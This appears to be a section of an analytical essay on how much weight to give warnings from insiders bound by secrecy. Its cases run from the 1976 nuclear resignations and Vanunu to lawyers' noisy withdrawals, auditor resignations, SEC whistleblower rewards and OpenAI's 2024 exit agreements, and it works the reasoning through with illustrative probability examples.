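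This can be reasonable, since governments do sometimes learn things in secret that nobody else knows, but the label "secret" can give a claim more weight without adding any content. The effect may not carry over to vague warnings, because the participants in the experiments had some information to assess and the audience for a vague warning has almost none. If it does, it would help anyone who invokes secrets, whether critic or official, and would have made both Wyden's warnings and Cotton's charge of distortion more persuasive.

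## Insiders who warned about nuclear plants and weapons

Wyden's warnings mostly concern legal opinions and intelligence programmes, which outsiders can't examine until the government releases the documents. Nuclear engineers more often warn about physical objects such as valves and pipes, which an inspector can examine. Their warnings are easier to test if the engineers identify the part and someone with access is willing to check it.

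### The resignations of 1976

On 2 February 1976 Dale Bridenbaugh, Richard Hubbard and Gregory Minor resigned from General Electric (GE), which designed many American reactors. TIME reported that the three middle managers were leaving well-paid jobs to campaign for a California ballot measure that would curb new reactors. Minor (1976) wrote in his resignation letter that reactors, the fuel cycle and waste stores "are not safe". Giving up those jobs was evidence that the three men were sincere, but a reader could not check a claim as broad as Minor's.

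Robert Pollard had resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on 13 January. He had managed its licensing review of Indian Point 3, one of three reactors on a site north of New York City. According to the NRC, its chairman learned of the resignation minutes later from a CBS reporter filming an interview with him. Pollard called Indian Point "an accident waiting to happen", as TIME's *Weighing the Evidence* reported.

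In testimony to Congress soon afterwards, all four men were much more specific. Pollard (1976), in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, started with the pipes that pass through the containment, the sealed structure around a reactor. NRC rules required these pipes to have valves that were locked shut or closed automatically, unless someone could justify another arrangement. Many pipes at Indian Point 3 had neither kind, yet the staff had approved the design as meeting the "intent" of the rules. When Pollard asked the agency's specialists why, they said they knew the design did not comply, that other licensed plants were no different and that it was too late to change it. He also warned that water from an accident could submerge valves needed to control it, and that duplicate safety systems had cables so close together that one fire could disable both.

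The three GE engineers raised dozens of issues, including the design of the company's containments. GE used a pool of water to condense the steam from an accident, which allowed the containments to be small. Violent shaking at two German plants in 1972 and tests that began in 1973 had shown that steam entering the pool could exert forces the designers had not allowed for. The NRC later acknowledged that these forces could have put the containment at risk in an accident.

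GE and the regulator both replied that the critics had raised nothing new. GE's Gail Ross told a meeting in March that the critics had "not come up with a single new issue", according to the transcript of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Working Group No. 4* (1976). The NRC (1976) told a congressman that Pollard's points "are not new" and that a special task group had found the agency's consideration of each one adequate.

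Ross was speaking to a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, and the panel's chairman had just said that one of the engineers' issues was new to its members. Moeller (1976), in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, listed six such issues on the panel's behalf. The NRC's staff had never mentioned four of them to the panel because it had judged that they were not problems. Old problems can still be serious, and even if the regulator learned nothing from the warnings, most of the public was hearing about these problems for the first time.

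The meaning of "resolved" was also unclear. In April the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1976) listed several matters that the staff considered resolved but the committee did not, including failures in which one cause disables several safety systems.

The head of Consolidated Edison, which built Indian Point, offered a different reassurance, that the plant had run for twelve years without harming the public. This was weak evidence of safety, because a reactor with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious accident each year would still have an 89% chance of running for twelve years without one. That risk is ten thousand times the limit Moeller's committee wanted for new reactors, which was one chance in a million per year. Most of the twelve years also came from Indian Point 1, an older reactor that the NRC had since refused to let run without safety improvements.

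Because Pollard cited documents, others could also catch his mistakes, which they could not have done with the phrase "an accident waiting to happen". He quoted a paper saying that the committee's members were "appalled" by the electrical layout of Indian Point 2 in 1970. Moeller had the minutes searched and reported that the word did not appear in them. The quotation was therefore doubtful, but Pollard's main point held up, because the members had been dissatisfied with the layout and the owner had made several changes.

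### How the specific concerns fared

| Concern in 1976 | What later came out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Steam forces on GE containments | Owners fitted new steam outlets and strengthened the structures | Supported |
| Cables of duplicate safety systems too close together | NRC fire rules of 1980 required separation or barriers across the industry | Supported as a general problem |
| Containment valves that depend on operators | The containment at Three Mile Island stayed unsealed for hours in 1979, and the NRC tightened its rules | Partly supported |
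| Outdated training simulators, inconsistent control rooms | The Three Mile Island inquiry strongly criticised training and control-room design | Partly supported |
| Cracks in the pipes that spread water inside the reactor | GE found them in 6 of 20 plants, but no pipe had broken apart | Real, danger not shown |
| Emergency sprays that narrow in steam | GE confirmed this for some nozzles, and later tests satisfied the NRC | Real, danger not borne out |
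| Flywheel fragments after a large pipe suddenly breaks | No commercial reactor has had such a break | Untested |

The engineers were mostly right that the faults existed, but less often right about how dangerous they were. The containment concern held up best, partly because of a document the public had not seen. In *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, Hanauer (1972) had advised colleagues at the NRC's predecessor to discourage this type of containment and eventually stop licensing it. Joseph Hendrie, a senior colleague, replied that the idea was attractive but that such a reversal "could well be the end of nuclear power". The concern was therefore not new, and the regulator had set it aside partly for reasons other than engineering.

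The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania does not by itself support any row of the table. It began with a loss of feedwater and a valve that stuck open, at a reactor GE had not designed, and none of the four men had predicted it. The inquiry is useful evidence about simulators because its investigators examined the one used for training and found that it could not reproduce the combination of readings that had misled the operators. In 1976 the NRC's staff had seen no problem with simulators.

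### Dissent inside the regulator

Pollard also complained that NRC managers disregarded the views of individual staff members. Congress's audit office, the GAO, later surveyed the agency's reviewers. Almost 97% thought plant designs were adequate or more cautious than necessary, but a large majority thought that some important safety items were going unreviewed or that time pressure limited their work. Most reviewers therefore disagreed with Pollard about the reactors, though they broadly shared his view of the review process.

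In 1980 the NRC adopted a formal procedure for "differing professional opinions", its term for employees' disagreements with established agency positions. The employee files a written objection. A panel of three, including one member chosen from names the employee suggests, studies it and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal and can ask the agency to publish the file. The procedure suits an insider bound by secrecy because the panel can read confidential documents that the employee could not lawfully show to a journalist.

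Two well-known cases suggest that the procedure gets an objection examined but can be slow. In 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began objecting to a policy that let plants keep some cracked steam-generator tubes in service. A tube at Indian Point 2 failed in February 2000, but a panel of the NRC's advisers did not report on his objection until 2001. The panel found that several of his points deserved more research but did not condemn the policy. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his objection, then rejected his appeal in September 2014, shortly after the Associated Press reported on the leaked file.

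The agency is judging its own decisions in such cases, so a rejection reassures outsiders less than one from an independent body would. Even when the agency accepts that a problem exists, the repair may still take a long time. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the advocacy group Project on Government Oversight, found that some "high priority" safety issues had stayed open for nearly 20 years.

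### The Reed Report

The three GE engineers also drew attention to a secret company study, which GE refused to publish. A team under Charles Reed, a senior vice president, had finished it in 1975. The NRC's commissioners voted to release their copy in 1980, but GE sued to stop them. In 1986 the commissioners decided to withhold it, partly to encourage companies to keep writing such candid studies. GE released the study at a press conference on 24 July 1987, according to the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1987).

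During those years people guessed at what the Reed Report contained. In a legal filing opposing disclosure, General Electric (1978) complained that the engineers' testimony had implied that the report contained undisclosed safety issues. When excerpts leaked from a lawsuit in 1987, some newspaper stories suggested that the NRC had conspired with GE to hide the report. The Cleveland Plain Dealer (1987) cited company papers in which GE engineers asked the company to stop selling certain reactors because they were unsafe. By 1989 a Californian environmental group was saying that the Reed Report itself had recommended stopping sales, and it petitioned the NRC to fix or close every GE reactor. The NRC refused, in a decision that Wessman (1990) forwarded to a plant owner.

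General Electric's *Nuclear Reactor Study* (1975) is less dramatic than its reputation suggests. Its stated aim was better "availability and capability", which roughly means reactors that run more of the time and nearer full power. Reed had told Congress that it "was not a safety review", and much of it concerns lost output and competition. But it also warned that two of GE's containment types would probably need redesign and modification, and that parts inside the newest reactor might not last the planned 40 years. In 1978 GE gave the NRC a list of 25 issues with "some safety significance". NRC staff reviewed the whole report in 1987 and identified six more. They concluded that the agency had already known of every safety issue in it and that none justified curtailing a reactor's operation.

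In Grossman's apple example, a seller who could disclose and does not must be hiding the worst. That reasoning works poorly here because it assumes that disclosure itself does the seller no harm. GE had a motive to keep its faults secret even if none of them was dangerous, because its rivals would have benefited from a frank list.

The NRC's early reassurance deserved somewhat more weight because two of its staff had read the report at GE's Washington office in February 1976 and found no new safety concerns. But they worked for the agency that licensed these reactors, and a serious new problem would have embarrassed it as well as GE. Outsiders could not determine whether the report raised new concerns until they could read it themselves.

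### Cracks at Tokyo Electric

Kei Sugaoka, a GE inspector, worked on the Fukushima Daiichi 1 reactor for its owner, Tokyo Electric, in 1989. He found cracks in the steam dryer, a large metal assembly that removes water droplets from the steam. By Sugaoka's account, Tokyo Electric had the inspectors cut footage of the cracks from the video record. GE later laid him off, and in 2000 he wrote to the Japanese ministry that regulated nuclear plants.

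Unlike Minor's resignation letter, Sugaoka's complaint identified a reactor, a component and a year. It also accused the company of falsifying a record, which could be compared with GE's own papers. The authorities' inquiry still took two years. They gave Tokyo Electric material that identified Sugaoka, and at first relied heavily on the company's answers. The inquiry sped up once GE began to cooperate.

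On 29 August 2002 the regulator announced 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection and repair records at 13 reactors. Some of the cases involved cracks in the shroud, a steel cylinder around the core. The company's chairman and president resigned, and by mid-April 2003 all 17 of its reactors were shut for inspections. Investigators also found that the company had cheated on leak tests of Fukushima Daiichi 1's containment in 1991 and 1992 by pumping in air. The regulator closed that reactor for a year because of the cheating.

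Sugaoka was right about the records, and the problem extended beyond one reactor. The danger from the cracks was less clear. The regulator said they posed no immediate threat, and Japan soon changed its rules to let plants run with cracks that engineers had assessed.

The meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 do not change that assessment. A tsunami flooded the plant's power supplies, and would have done so even if the dryers had been sound and the records accurate. The accident was about equally likely whether or not Sugaoka's claim was true, so it tells us almost nothing about the claim. Critics have argued that the same management habits led to both the falsified records and the poor tsunami defences. They may be right, but that would need separate evidence.

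The accident provides more evidence about GE's containments. All three reactors that melted down had the oldest type, the Mark I, and all three containments leaked. In 1986 Harold Denton, a senior NRC official, had put the chance of a Mark I failing in a severe accident at "something like" 90%, according to a trade newsletter quoted in the NRC's 1989 decision. If failures were independent, three out of three would fail 73% of the time at that rate, compared with 0.1% of the time if the chance of failure were 10%. The true contrast is smaller because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. The leaks also don't vindicate the 1976 warning about steam forces in the pool, which concerned a different way for a containment to fail.

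### Vanunu and the Sunday Times

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician for about nine years at Dimona, a secret Israeli nuclear site, where he worked in an underground plant that separated plutonium. He had no regulator to write to. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors had no right to enter, and American scientists who toured the site in the 1960s had found no weapons work. Before leaving in 1985, he secretly took about 60 photographs.

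In 1986 Vanunu offered his story to the Sunday Times, which had good reason to be careful because it had published forged Hitler diaries three years earlier. Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, questioned him for two days on the paper's behalf. The Sunday Times also showed the photographs and a record of his account to Theodore Taylor, who had designed American bombs. Both experts found the account convincing.

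Vanunu's account was persuasive because it was detailed. Anyone can claim that a country has secret bombs, but to fake his account, a hoaxer would have had to invent quantities and process steps for a whole chemical plant, make them consistent with one another and with physics, and produce matching photographs. Vanunu also had to reveal the secrets themselves to be believed, because zero-knowledge methods of verifying a warhead were still decades away.

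The evidence for the size of the arsenal was weaker. The paper reported that Israel might have 100 to 200 warheads, but the photographs could not show how many it had finished. The estimate came from Vanunu's production figures, which implied about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year. At 4 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for ten bombs a year, or 200 in twenty years, and 100 if the plant had averaged half that output. Recent independent estimates are about 90.

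Before the article appeared on 5 October 1986, an Israeli agent lured Vanunu from London to Rome, where others drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. An Israeli court tried him in secret and convicted him of treason and espionage. He served 18 years in prison, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel still restricted his travel and his contact with foreigners.

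This punishment is weaker evidence of Vanunu's sincerity than a resignation would be, because he did not choose it, although he must have known he was taking a serious risk. It is better evidence that the secrets were real, because a government has little reason to convict someone of espionage for making up a story. Israel still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

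## Lawyers, auditors and directors who resign without saying why

The engineers who resigned in 1976 later explained their reasons to Congress in detail. Lawyers and auditors who find that a client is committing fraud often can't do that, because professional secrecy binds them. Company directors owe a similar duty to the company. Lenders and shareholders may see only the resignation. But such resignations are common enough for economists to study in large numbers, and a suspicious lender can often demand the borrower's records.

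### How a noisy withdrawal works

In a *noisy withdrawal*, a lawyer announces their resignation and disowns earlier documents but keeps the reasons confidential. *‘Noisy Withdrawal’ from Client's Fraud* (Daly, 2000) explains the term with a case adapted from Formal Opinion 92-366 of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national body for US lawyers. A small company applies for a bank loan. Its lawyer sends the bank an opinion letter formally stating that the company's contracts with its customers are legally enforceable. The lawyer later learns that someone had fraudulently altered some of the contracts beforehand. The company admits this but refuses to tell the bank.

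The lawyer should urge the client to put things right, and must stop acting if continuing would assist the fraud. Under the New York rule that Daly describes, the lawyer could then withdraw the opinion letter if the bank was still relying on it and the letter either was based on materially inaccurate information or was furthering a crime or fraud. The notice could be as short as "I no longer act for this company, and I withdraw my letter of 3 March". The lawyer could not add that the contracts were false or that the client had confessed.

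The bank still learns which letter its author no longer supports, and therefore which loan and contracts to worry about. It can call the customers and ask what they signed. It does not learn whether the trouble is fraud or an honest mistake, or how much money is at stake.

Some invented figures show how much it matters whether a lawyer leaves noisily or quietly. Suppose that 1% of such loans rest on false contracts, and that lawyers disown their letters in 20% of those cases and in 0.05% of honest ones. A bank that receives such a notice should raise its estimate of fraud from 1% to about 80%. Now suppose that lawyers quietly leave 30% of fraudulent clients and 10% of honest ones, since clients also change lawyers over fees and personalities. A quiet departure should raise the estimate only to about 3%. A bank that has received no notice should lower its estimate only from 1% to 0.8%, because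 most lawyers in this example don't send one even when there is fraud.

Lawyers seem to use the procedure rarely. Daly found no reported court decisions applying the New York rule and few anecdotes about it. A lawyer who alerts a bank and turns out to be wrong can expect the client to sue, and even asking whether the bank still relies on a letter may reveal the secret. Daly adds that some lawyers may have threatened a noisy withdrawal to persuade clients to stop the wrongdoing and repair the harm. Outsiders wouldn't hear about those successes, so the lack of reported cases doesn't prove that the rule was useless.

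### The quiet resignation at OPM Leasing

OPM Leasing Services borrowed money to buy computers, leased them to large companies and used the leases as security for more loans. *The Client-Fraud Dilemma* (Krach, 1987) recounts its history, drawing largely on the bankruptcy trustee's investigative report. OPM never really made money. It pledged the same computers for several loans, and from 1979 it forged documents to inflate the value of its leases. It obtained more than $196 million in loans on fraudulent leases.

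The New York law firm Singer Hutner had represented OPM since 1971 and wrote opinion letters that lenders relied on. On 12 June 1980 Myron Goodman, one of OPM's two owners, told the firm that there might have been "wrongful transactions" but refused to give a full account unless the firm promised complete confidentiality. OPM's in-house accountant met with the firm and described a multi-million-dollar fraud. The accountant said that Singer Hutner had unknowingly helped by writing letters based on false documents, and warned that OPM probably could not survive without further fraud.

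Two legal ethics experts hired by Singer Hutner advised that the firm was neither allowed nor required to disclose the false leases, which they regarded as a past and completed fraud. They said it could keep OPM as a client if Goodman assured it that the wrongdoing had stopped, and recommended that OPM certify each new transaction in writing. This safeguard relied on the honesty of the people suspected of fraud. OPM raised another $70 million on fraudulent leases after June 1980.

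In September the firm voted to stop representing OPM. When asked why, it said only that both sides had agreed to part ways. OPM hired another law firm, which unwittingly helped it obtain more than $15 million in further fraudulent loans before OPM filed for bankruptcy in March 1981. Goodman went to prison for 12 years and the other owner, Mordecai Weissman, for 10, according to The New York Times Magazine's *Ethics and The Law*.

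Outsiders had one strong clue, which was that OPM provided more than 60% of Singer Hutner's revenue. Law firms seldom give up that much income over a minor disagreement, so the resignation was a costly signal in Spence's sense, but the firm's bland explanation made it easier to overlook. The new lawyers apparently did wonder about the resignation. The Harvard Crimson's *Ethical Difficulties*, which leaves out the names but is clearly about this case, describes a lawyer at the incoming firm telephoning an old law-school friend at the outgoing one to ask whether there was anything to know about the company. The friend kept silent, and the incoming firm eventually lost $600,000. Krach reports that one of the ethics experts had told a Singer Hutner partner not to warn even a close personal friend.

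A noisy withdrawal in September could have alerted lenders holding the firm's letters and might have prevented the last $15 million or so of fraudulent loans, about 8% of the total. But most of the damage came earlier, while the lawyers were still working for OPM and, after June, accepting Goodman's assurances. The trustee thought the experts had given their advice in good faith but called it "the worst possible" for OPM, its lenders and both law firms.

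### What the bar allowed

The ABA was rewriting its model ethics rules, which each state can adopt or alter, when the OPM case became public. The draft would have let lawyers reveal a client's secrets to prevent or repair serious financial harm from the client's fraud. In February 1983 the ABA's House of Delegates voted this down. Under the rule the delegates preferred, a lawyer in Singer Hutner's position could do little more than leave quietly. Many trial lawyers feared that clients would stop confiding in lawyers who might report them. This is a serious objection, because a lawyer who hears less about a client's plans has fewer chances to talk the client out of a bad one.

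In August the delegates softened this by adding a comment to the confidentiality rule. Under the comment, nothing in the rules prevents a lawyer from "giving notice of the fact of withdrawal" or from disowning an opinion or document. *Rule 1.6 and the Noisy Withdrawal* describes the comment as a political compromise and a "loophole". In effect, the ABA let lawyers act in ways that could lead a banker to guess the secret, though they were still prohibited from stating it.

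Formal Opinion 92-366 tried in 1992 to settle how far the loophole went. It concluded that the lawyer in the bank-loan case could disown the letter if the client was still using it to commit fraud or planned to, even though the bank would probably infer the reason. If the fraud was over and the client had no further use for the lawyer's work, the lawyer could resign but could not disown any earlier work. Some members of the ABA's committee dissented vigorously. The distinction would have been hard to apply at OPM, where the experts thought the fraud was over but the accountant thought it must be continuing.

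After the scandals at Enron and other companies, the ABA changed its model rule in August 2003. The rule now permits lawyers to disclose what is necessary to prevent, mitigate or rectify substantial financial harm from a client's crime or fraud, if the client used the lawyer's services to further it. *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality and Clients' Crimes and Frauds* quotes the current text, which is close to the draft that ABA delegates had rejected 20 years earlier. Maryland had adopted that draft in 1986. In states with such a rule, a lawyer in the bank-loan case can tell the bank about the altered contracts.

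In Formal Opinion 519, issued in December 2025, the ABA advised lawyers who withdraw in the middle of a court case to tell the judge as little as possible about their reasons and to begin with a stock phrase such as "professional considerations". Lawyers can use the same phrase whether a client has left a bill unpaid or plans to lie in court. The phrase protects the client because a listener can learn almost nothing from it, which makes it nearly neutral in Milgrom's sense.

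### The proposal to make lawyers leave noisily

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, to set minimum standards for lawyers who represent listed companies. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys*, published in November 2002, would have required lawyers to report evidence of serious violations to their superiors in the company and, if necessary, to its board.

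The proposal also covered what lawyers must do if the board did nothing. As Mondaq (2002) summarised it, an outside lawyer who believed that a continuing or imminent violation would probably cause substantial financial injury would have to stop representing the company. The lawyer would then write to the SEC that the withdrawal was for "professional considerations" and disown any tainted documents filed with it. A lawyer employed by the company could keep the job but would still have to disown the documents.

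The phrase "professional considerations" would have been informative here, because the rule reserved this kind of notice for suspected violations that a board had failed to fix. The SEC could then have demanded the company's records, which it can do without first knowing what is wrong.

Lawyers objected strongly. *SEC Plan Takes Disclosure Too Far*, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, argued that the proposal went beyond what Congress had asked for and that the SEC should first see whether reporting to the board worked. In January 2003 the SEC adopted the duty to report inside the company and put off the rest. It offered an alternative in which the company, rather than the lawyer, would announce the withdrawal. The ABA opposed both versions in a letter of 2 April 2003 (cited in Moser and Keller, *Sarbanes-Oxley 307*, 2004). It expected the rules already adopted to work well enough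 that there would be no need to risk the harm of compulsory withdrawal. That July, New England Biz Law Update (2003) described the comments on the original plan as "overwhelmingly negative" and reported that the SEC had still not said when it would act.

The SEC never adopted either version. A later commentary on vLex defends the SEC's inaction, partly on the grounds that it is hard to judge which violations are serious enough to count. It also questions whether the SEC still has the power to make new rules under that part of the act. The 2003 rules allow, but don't require, a lawyer to give the SEC confidential information to prevent a serious violation. An outsider therefore can't treat a lawyer's silence as a sign that all is well. Silence would have been more reassuring under a compulsory rule that lawyers obeyed, but only about problems they had discovered.

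### What companies must disclose when auditors and directors leave

Auditors and directors leave more visibly than lawyers do, because a listed US company must announce their departures. It generally has four business days to file a Form 8-K, a public notice of an important event.

Under Item 4.01 of the form, a company must state whether its auditor resigned, declined to continue or was dismissed. It must also report any disagreement from the previous two years about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit that was serious enough that the auditor would have mentioned it in its report if it had not been settled. The company must report certain warnings from the auditor too, such as a warning that it can no longer rely on what managers tell it. But the company does not have to say why the auditor left.

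The company must show the departing auditor this account and ask for a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees with it. The letter also becomes public, so the auditor can openly contradict the company, but only about what the form covers. An auditor that left because it vaguely distrusted the chief executive, but had no formal disagreement, can truthfully write that it agrees with the entire account.

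Item 5.02 gives directors a similar right, but it depends even more on how they leave. If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows about it, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director has written about the circumstances. The director can also send a further letter correcting the company's description. Otherwise, the company only has to announce the departure and its date. A worried director who wants to avoid a fight can therefore cite other commitments, and the filing won't mention the worry.

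Auditors also have a duty similar to the one the SEC failed to impose on lawyers. Under a 1995 law, an auditor who finds a serious illegal act that managers have not remedied must in some circumstances report it to the board. The board then has one business day to notify the SEC. If the auditor does not receive a copy of that notice in time, it must give the SEC its own report by the end of the next business day, even if it also resigns. The report contains the auditor's actual conclusions, so the SEC learns far more than it would from an unexplained resignation, but the public learns nothing at that stage.

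### What share prices can show

Economists use event studies to measure how informative these departures are. They take a company's share return over a few days around the announcement and subtract the return expected from the overall market's movement. They average this "abnormal" return over many companies, so that unrelated news about each one tends to cancel out.

*The Market Effects of Auditor Resignations* (Wells and Loudder, 1997) found that share prices fell on average when investors learned that an auditor had resigned. *Auditor Resignations* (Shu, 2000) found that auditors were more likely to resign from clients whose risk of being sued had grown, so investors had some reason to worry. But it also found that auditors were more likely to leave clients that no longer suited the rest of the auditor's business, which is not a sign of fraud.

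In *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?* (2017), Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz studied unexpected departures by independent directors, who are not company managers. Share prices fell on average when the departures were announced. The companies then performed worse and were more likely to correct their published profits, face shareholder lawsuits and suffer an extreme fall in share price. Losing a good director might itself cause such troubles, so the economists compared these departures with directors' deaths, which are unrelated to a company's prospects. The comparison suggested that directors were leaving because they saw trouble coming.

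An average fall in share prices can be solid evidence about departures as a class but weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose that fraud would cost a company half its value, and that investors put the chance of fraud at 5% before an auditor resigns and 11% afterwards. The share price should fall by about 3%. Most people would call that a clear reaction, yet investors would still put the chance of no fraud at 89%.

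Such a fall is also hard to detect in a single company. If a share typically moves by 3% a day for unrelated reasons, it will typically move by about 5% over three days, which easily hides a 3% reaction. Averaging 100 independent cases cuts this noise to about 0.5%, so the reaction becomes visible. But the average doesn't show how the falls are spread. If 90 of the 100 shares don't move and ten fall by 30%, the average fall is still 3%.

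Two well-known departures show how far single cases can stray from the pattern. Jeffrey Skilling resigned as Enron's chief executive in August 2001, citing personal reasons, and the company went bankrupt less than four months later. In October 2024 the accounting firm Ernst & Young resigned as auditor of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, saying it was "unwilling to be associated with the financial statements prepared by management". The shares fell by about a third in a day. A committee set up by the board then reported no evidence of misconduct by managers, and in February 2025 the company filed its delayed accounts, approved by a new auditor, without restating earlier ones. Investors who took the resignation as proof of false accounts had gone too far. However, the company admitted to material weaknesses in its financial controls, so Ernst & Young may well have had good reasons to leave.

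### Who uncovers fraud, and the reward for telling the SEC

Auditors and regulators uncover fewer frauds than their roles suggest. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17% of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities.

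Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the rewards may not explain the whole gap. The study also includes only frauds that somebody caught, and those that insiders kept quiet about may look different.

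Congress created a similar reward for securities cases in 2010. People who voluntarily give the SEC original information can receive 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC keeps their identities confidential, and they can file anonymously through a lawyer. A tipster can therefore give the SEC the names and documents that a public warning would have to leave out.

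The reward works a little like Grossman's warranty, because it pays only if the claim leads to a successful case. That makes it worth more to people with good evidence than to people with none, but sending a tip is so easy that people with no evidence do it too. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 27,000 tips arrived in the year to September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. A tip alone is therefore very weak evidence of fraud. The SEC's staff have to sort the tips by their contents, which they can do because they see the details and can investigate them.

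SEC whistleblower awards have recently fallen. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025, an average of about $1.3 million. In fiscal 2024, it awarded more than $255 million to 47 people, or about $5.4 million each, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). A few very large awards can explain much of such a change. But the SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By August, the total for the year was slightly ahead of 2025, but the average award was at a record low, according to Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*.

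The SEC's whistleblower reward programme is less open to the professionals who most often resign in silence. Lawyers generally can't claim a reward for revealing a client's confidences unless the rules of their profession or the SEC allow the disclosure. Auditors and directors are also restricted, although some can qualify if they wait 120 days after raising the problem inside the company. The restrictions are meant to stop these professionals from selling what they learned in confidence instead of getting the company to fix the problem. They also give some of the best-informed insiders less reason to tell the SEC why they resigned.

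## OpenAI's exit agreements and the whistleblowing laws that followed

Until May 2024, nobody outside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, could look up the rules that bound its former staff. Unlike the public rules that stop a lawyer or an auditor from explaining a resignation, these were in private contracts that the signers had promised not to mention.

### How the exit papers worked

From at least 2017, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a LessWrong post co-written by Adam Scholl, quotes its main clauses. Signers agreed not to make derogatory statements about the company to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The promise had no end date, and the quoted clause did not exempt true statements.

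OpenAI enforced its exit agreements through pay. After 2019, much of an employee's pay came as equity that was earned, or "vested", over several years. In the exit papers, OpenAI threatened to take vested equity away from people who would not sign. It also controlled when staff could sell, so it could make someone's equity almost useless without cancelling it.

The signer also had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who exposed the agreements, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement's existence violated it (quoted in Willison, 2024).

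### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI, mainly forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign. He expected to lose his vested equity within 60 days. In a comment on LessWrong in May he put its value at about 85% of his family's net worth, and news outlets later estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. (AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, is a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies.)

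Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was a costly signal in Spence's sense. An employee who never expected to criticise OpenAI would have had no reason to give up a fortune by refusing. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise and was "not sure what I'd want to say yet". His refusal is good evidence that he sincerely distrusted the company, but it is not evidence that he knew of a particular hidden danger, and he did not claim to.

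Vox published Piper's report on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a post in which he wrote about the threat in the exit papers, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Vox then reported that Altman had signed company documents containing the power to take equity back. The dispute over what he knew has continued. Twelve former employees asked a judge in April 2025 to let them submit their views on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). One of them, Todor Markov, declared at the time that Altman had lied to staff about what he knew.

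On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also said it was releasing most of them from the non-disparagement term. The exceptions were people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but he had not known he would when he refused to sign.

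### What the silence had been worth

Before May 2024, the scarcity of criticism from former OpenAI employees was less reassuring than a reasonable outsider could have thought, as some invented figures show. Suppose that 20 safety researchers have left a company and none has criticised it. Each one who is free to speak has a 20% chance of criticising the company if something is badly wrong and a 5% chance if nothing is. An outsider who starts with a 50% estimate of a serious problem and believes that all 20 are free to speak should lower it to about 3%. If 19 of them have signed away the right to speak, only one person's silence is evidence, and the estimate should be about 46%.

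The outsider can't correct the mistake, because the 19 have also promised not to reveal that they signed. In the calculation built on Dye's model of silence, the public at least knew what share of insiders was gagged. Hiding a non-disparagement term makes silence look reassuring, when it would be uninformative if everyone knew about the term.

People who signed may also have had concerns about the company. Signing showed at most that they valued the freedom to criticise OpenAI less than their equity, and some did not see it as a choice between the two. One signer commented on the LessWrong post that it had never occurred to them that OpenAI could take back equity, and that they had assumed the term didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism.

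Some former employees still did not feel free to speak after the reversal. The LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but when it was written only five had publicly reported being released. One of them said the number might be so low because the release email, as they read it, cancelled the ban on criticism but not the promise to keep the agreement secret, so they had to ask OpenAI for permission to say they had been released. Other emails said only that the company "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. William Saunders, a former safety researcher who had signed, told TIME in June that he might still lose access to equity worth millions for giving an interview.

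Former employees, including Kokotajlo, who had refused the exit papers, also remained bound by the broader confidentiality agreements they had signed when they joined. Saunders pointed out that "confidential information" can include any non-public fact about a company, even an internal discussion that reveals nothing about its technology. After May 2024, released employees no longer had to stay silent, but they could in effect give only vague warnings. They could say "I think OpenAI is reckless" but could not describe the meeting that led them to think so.

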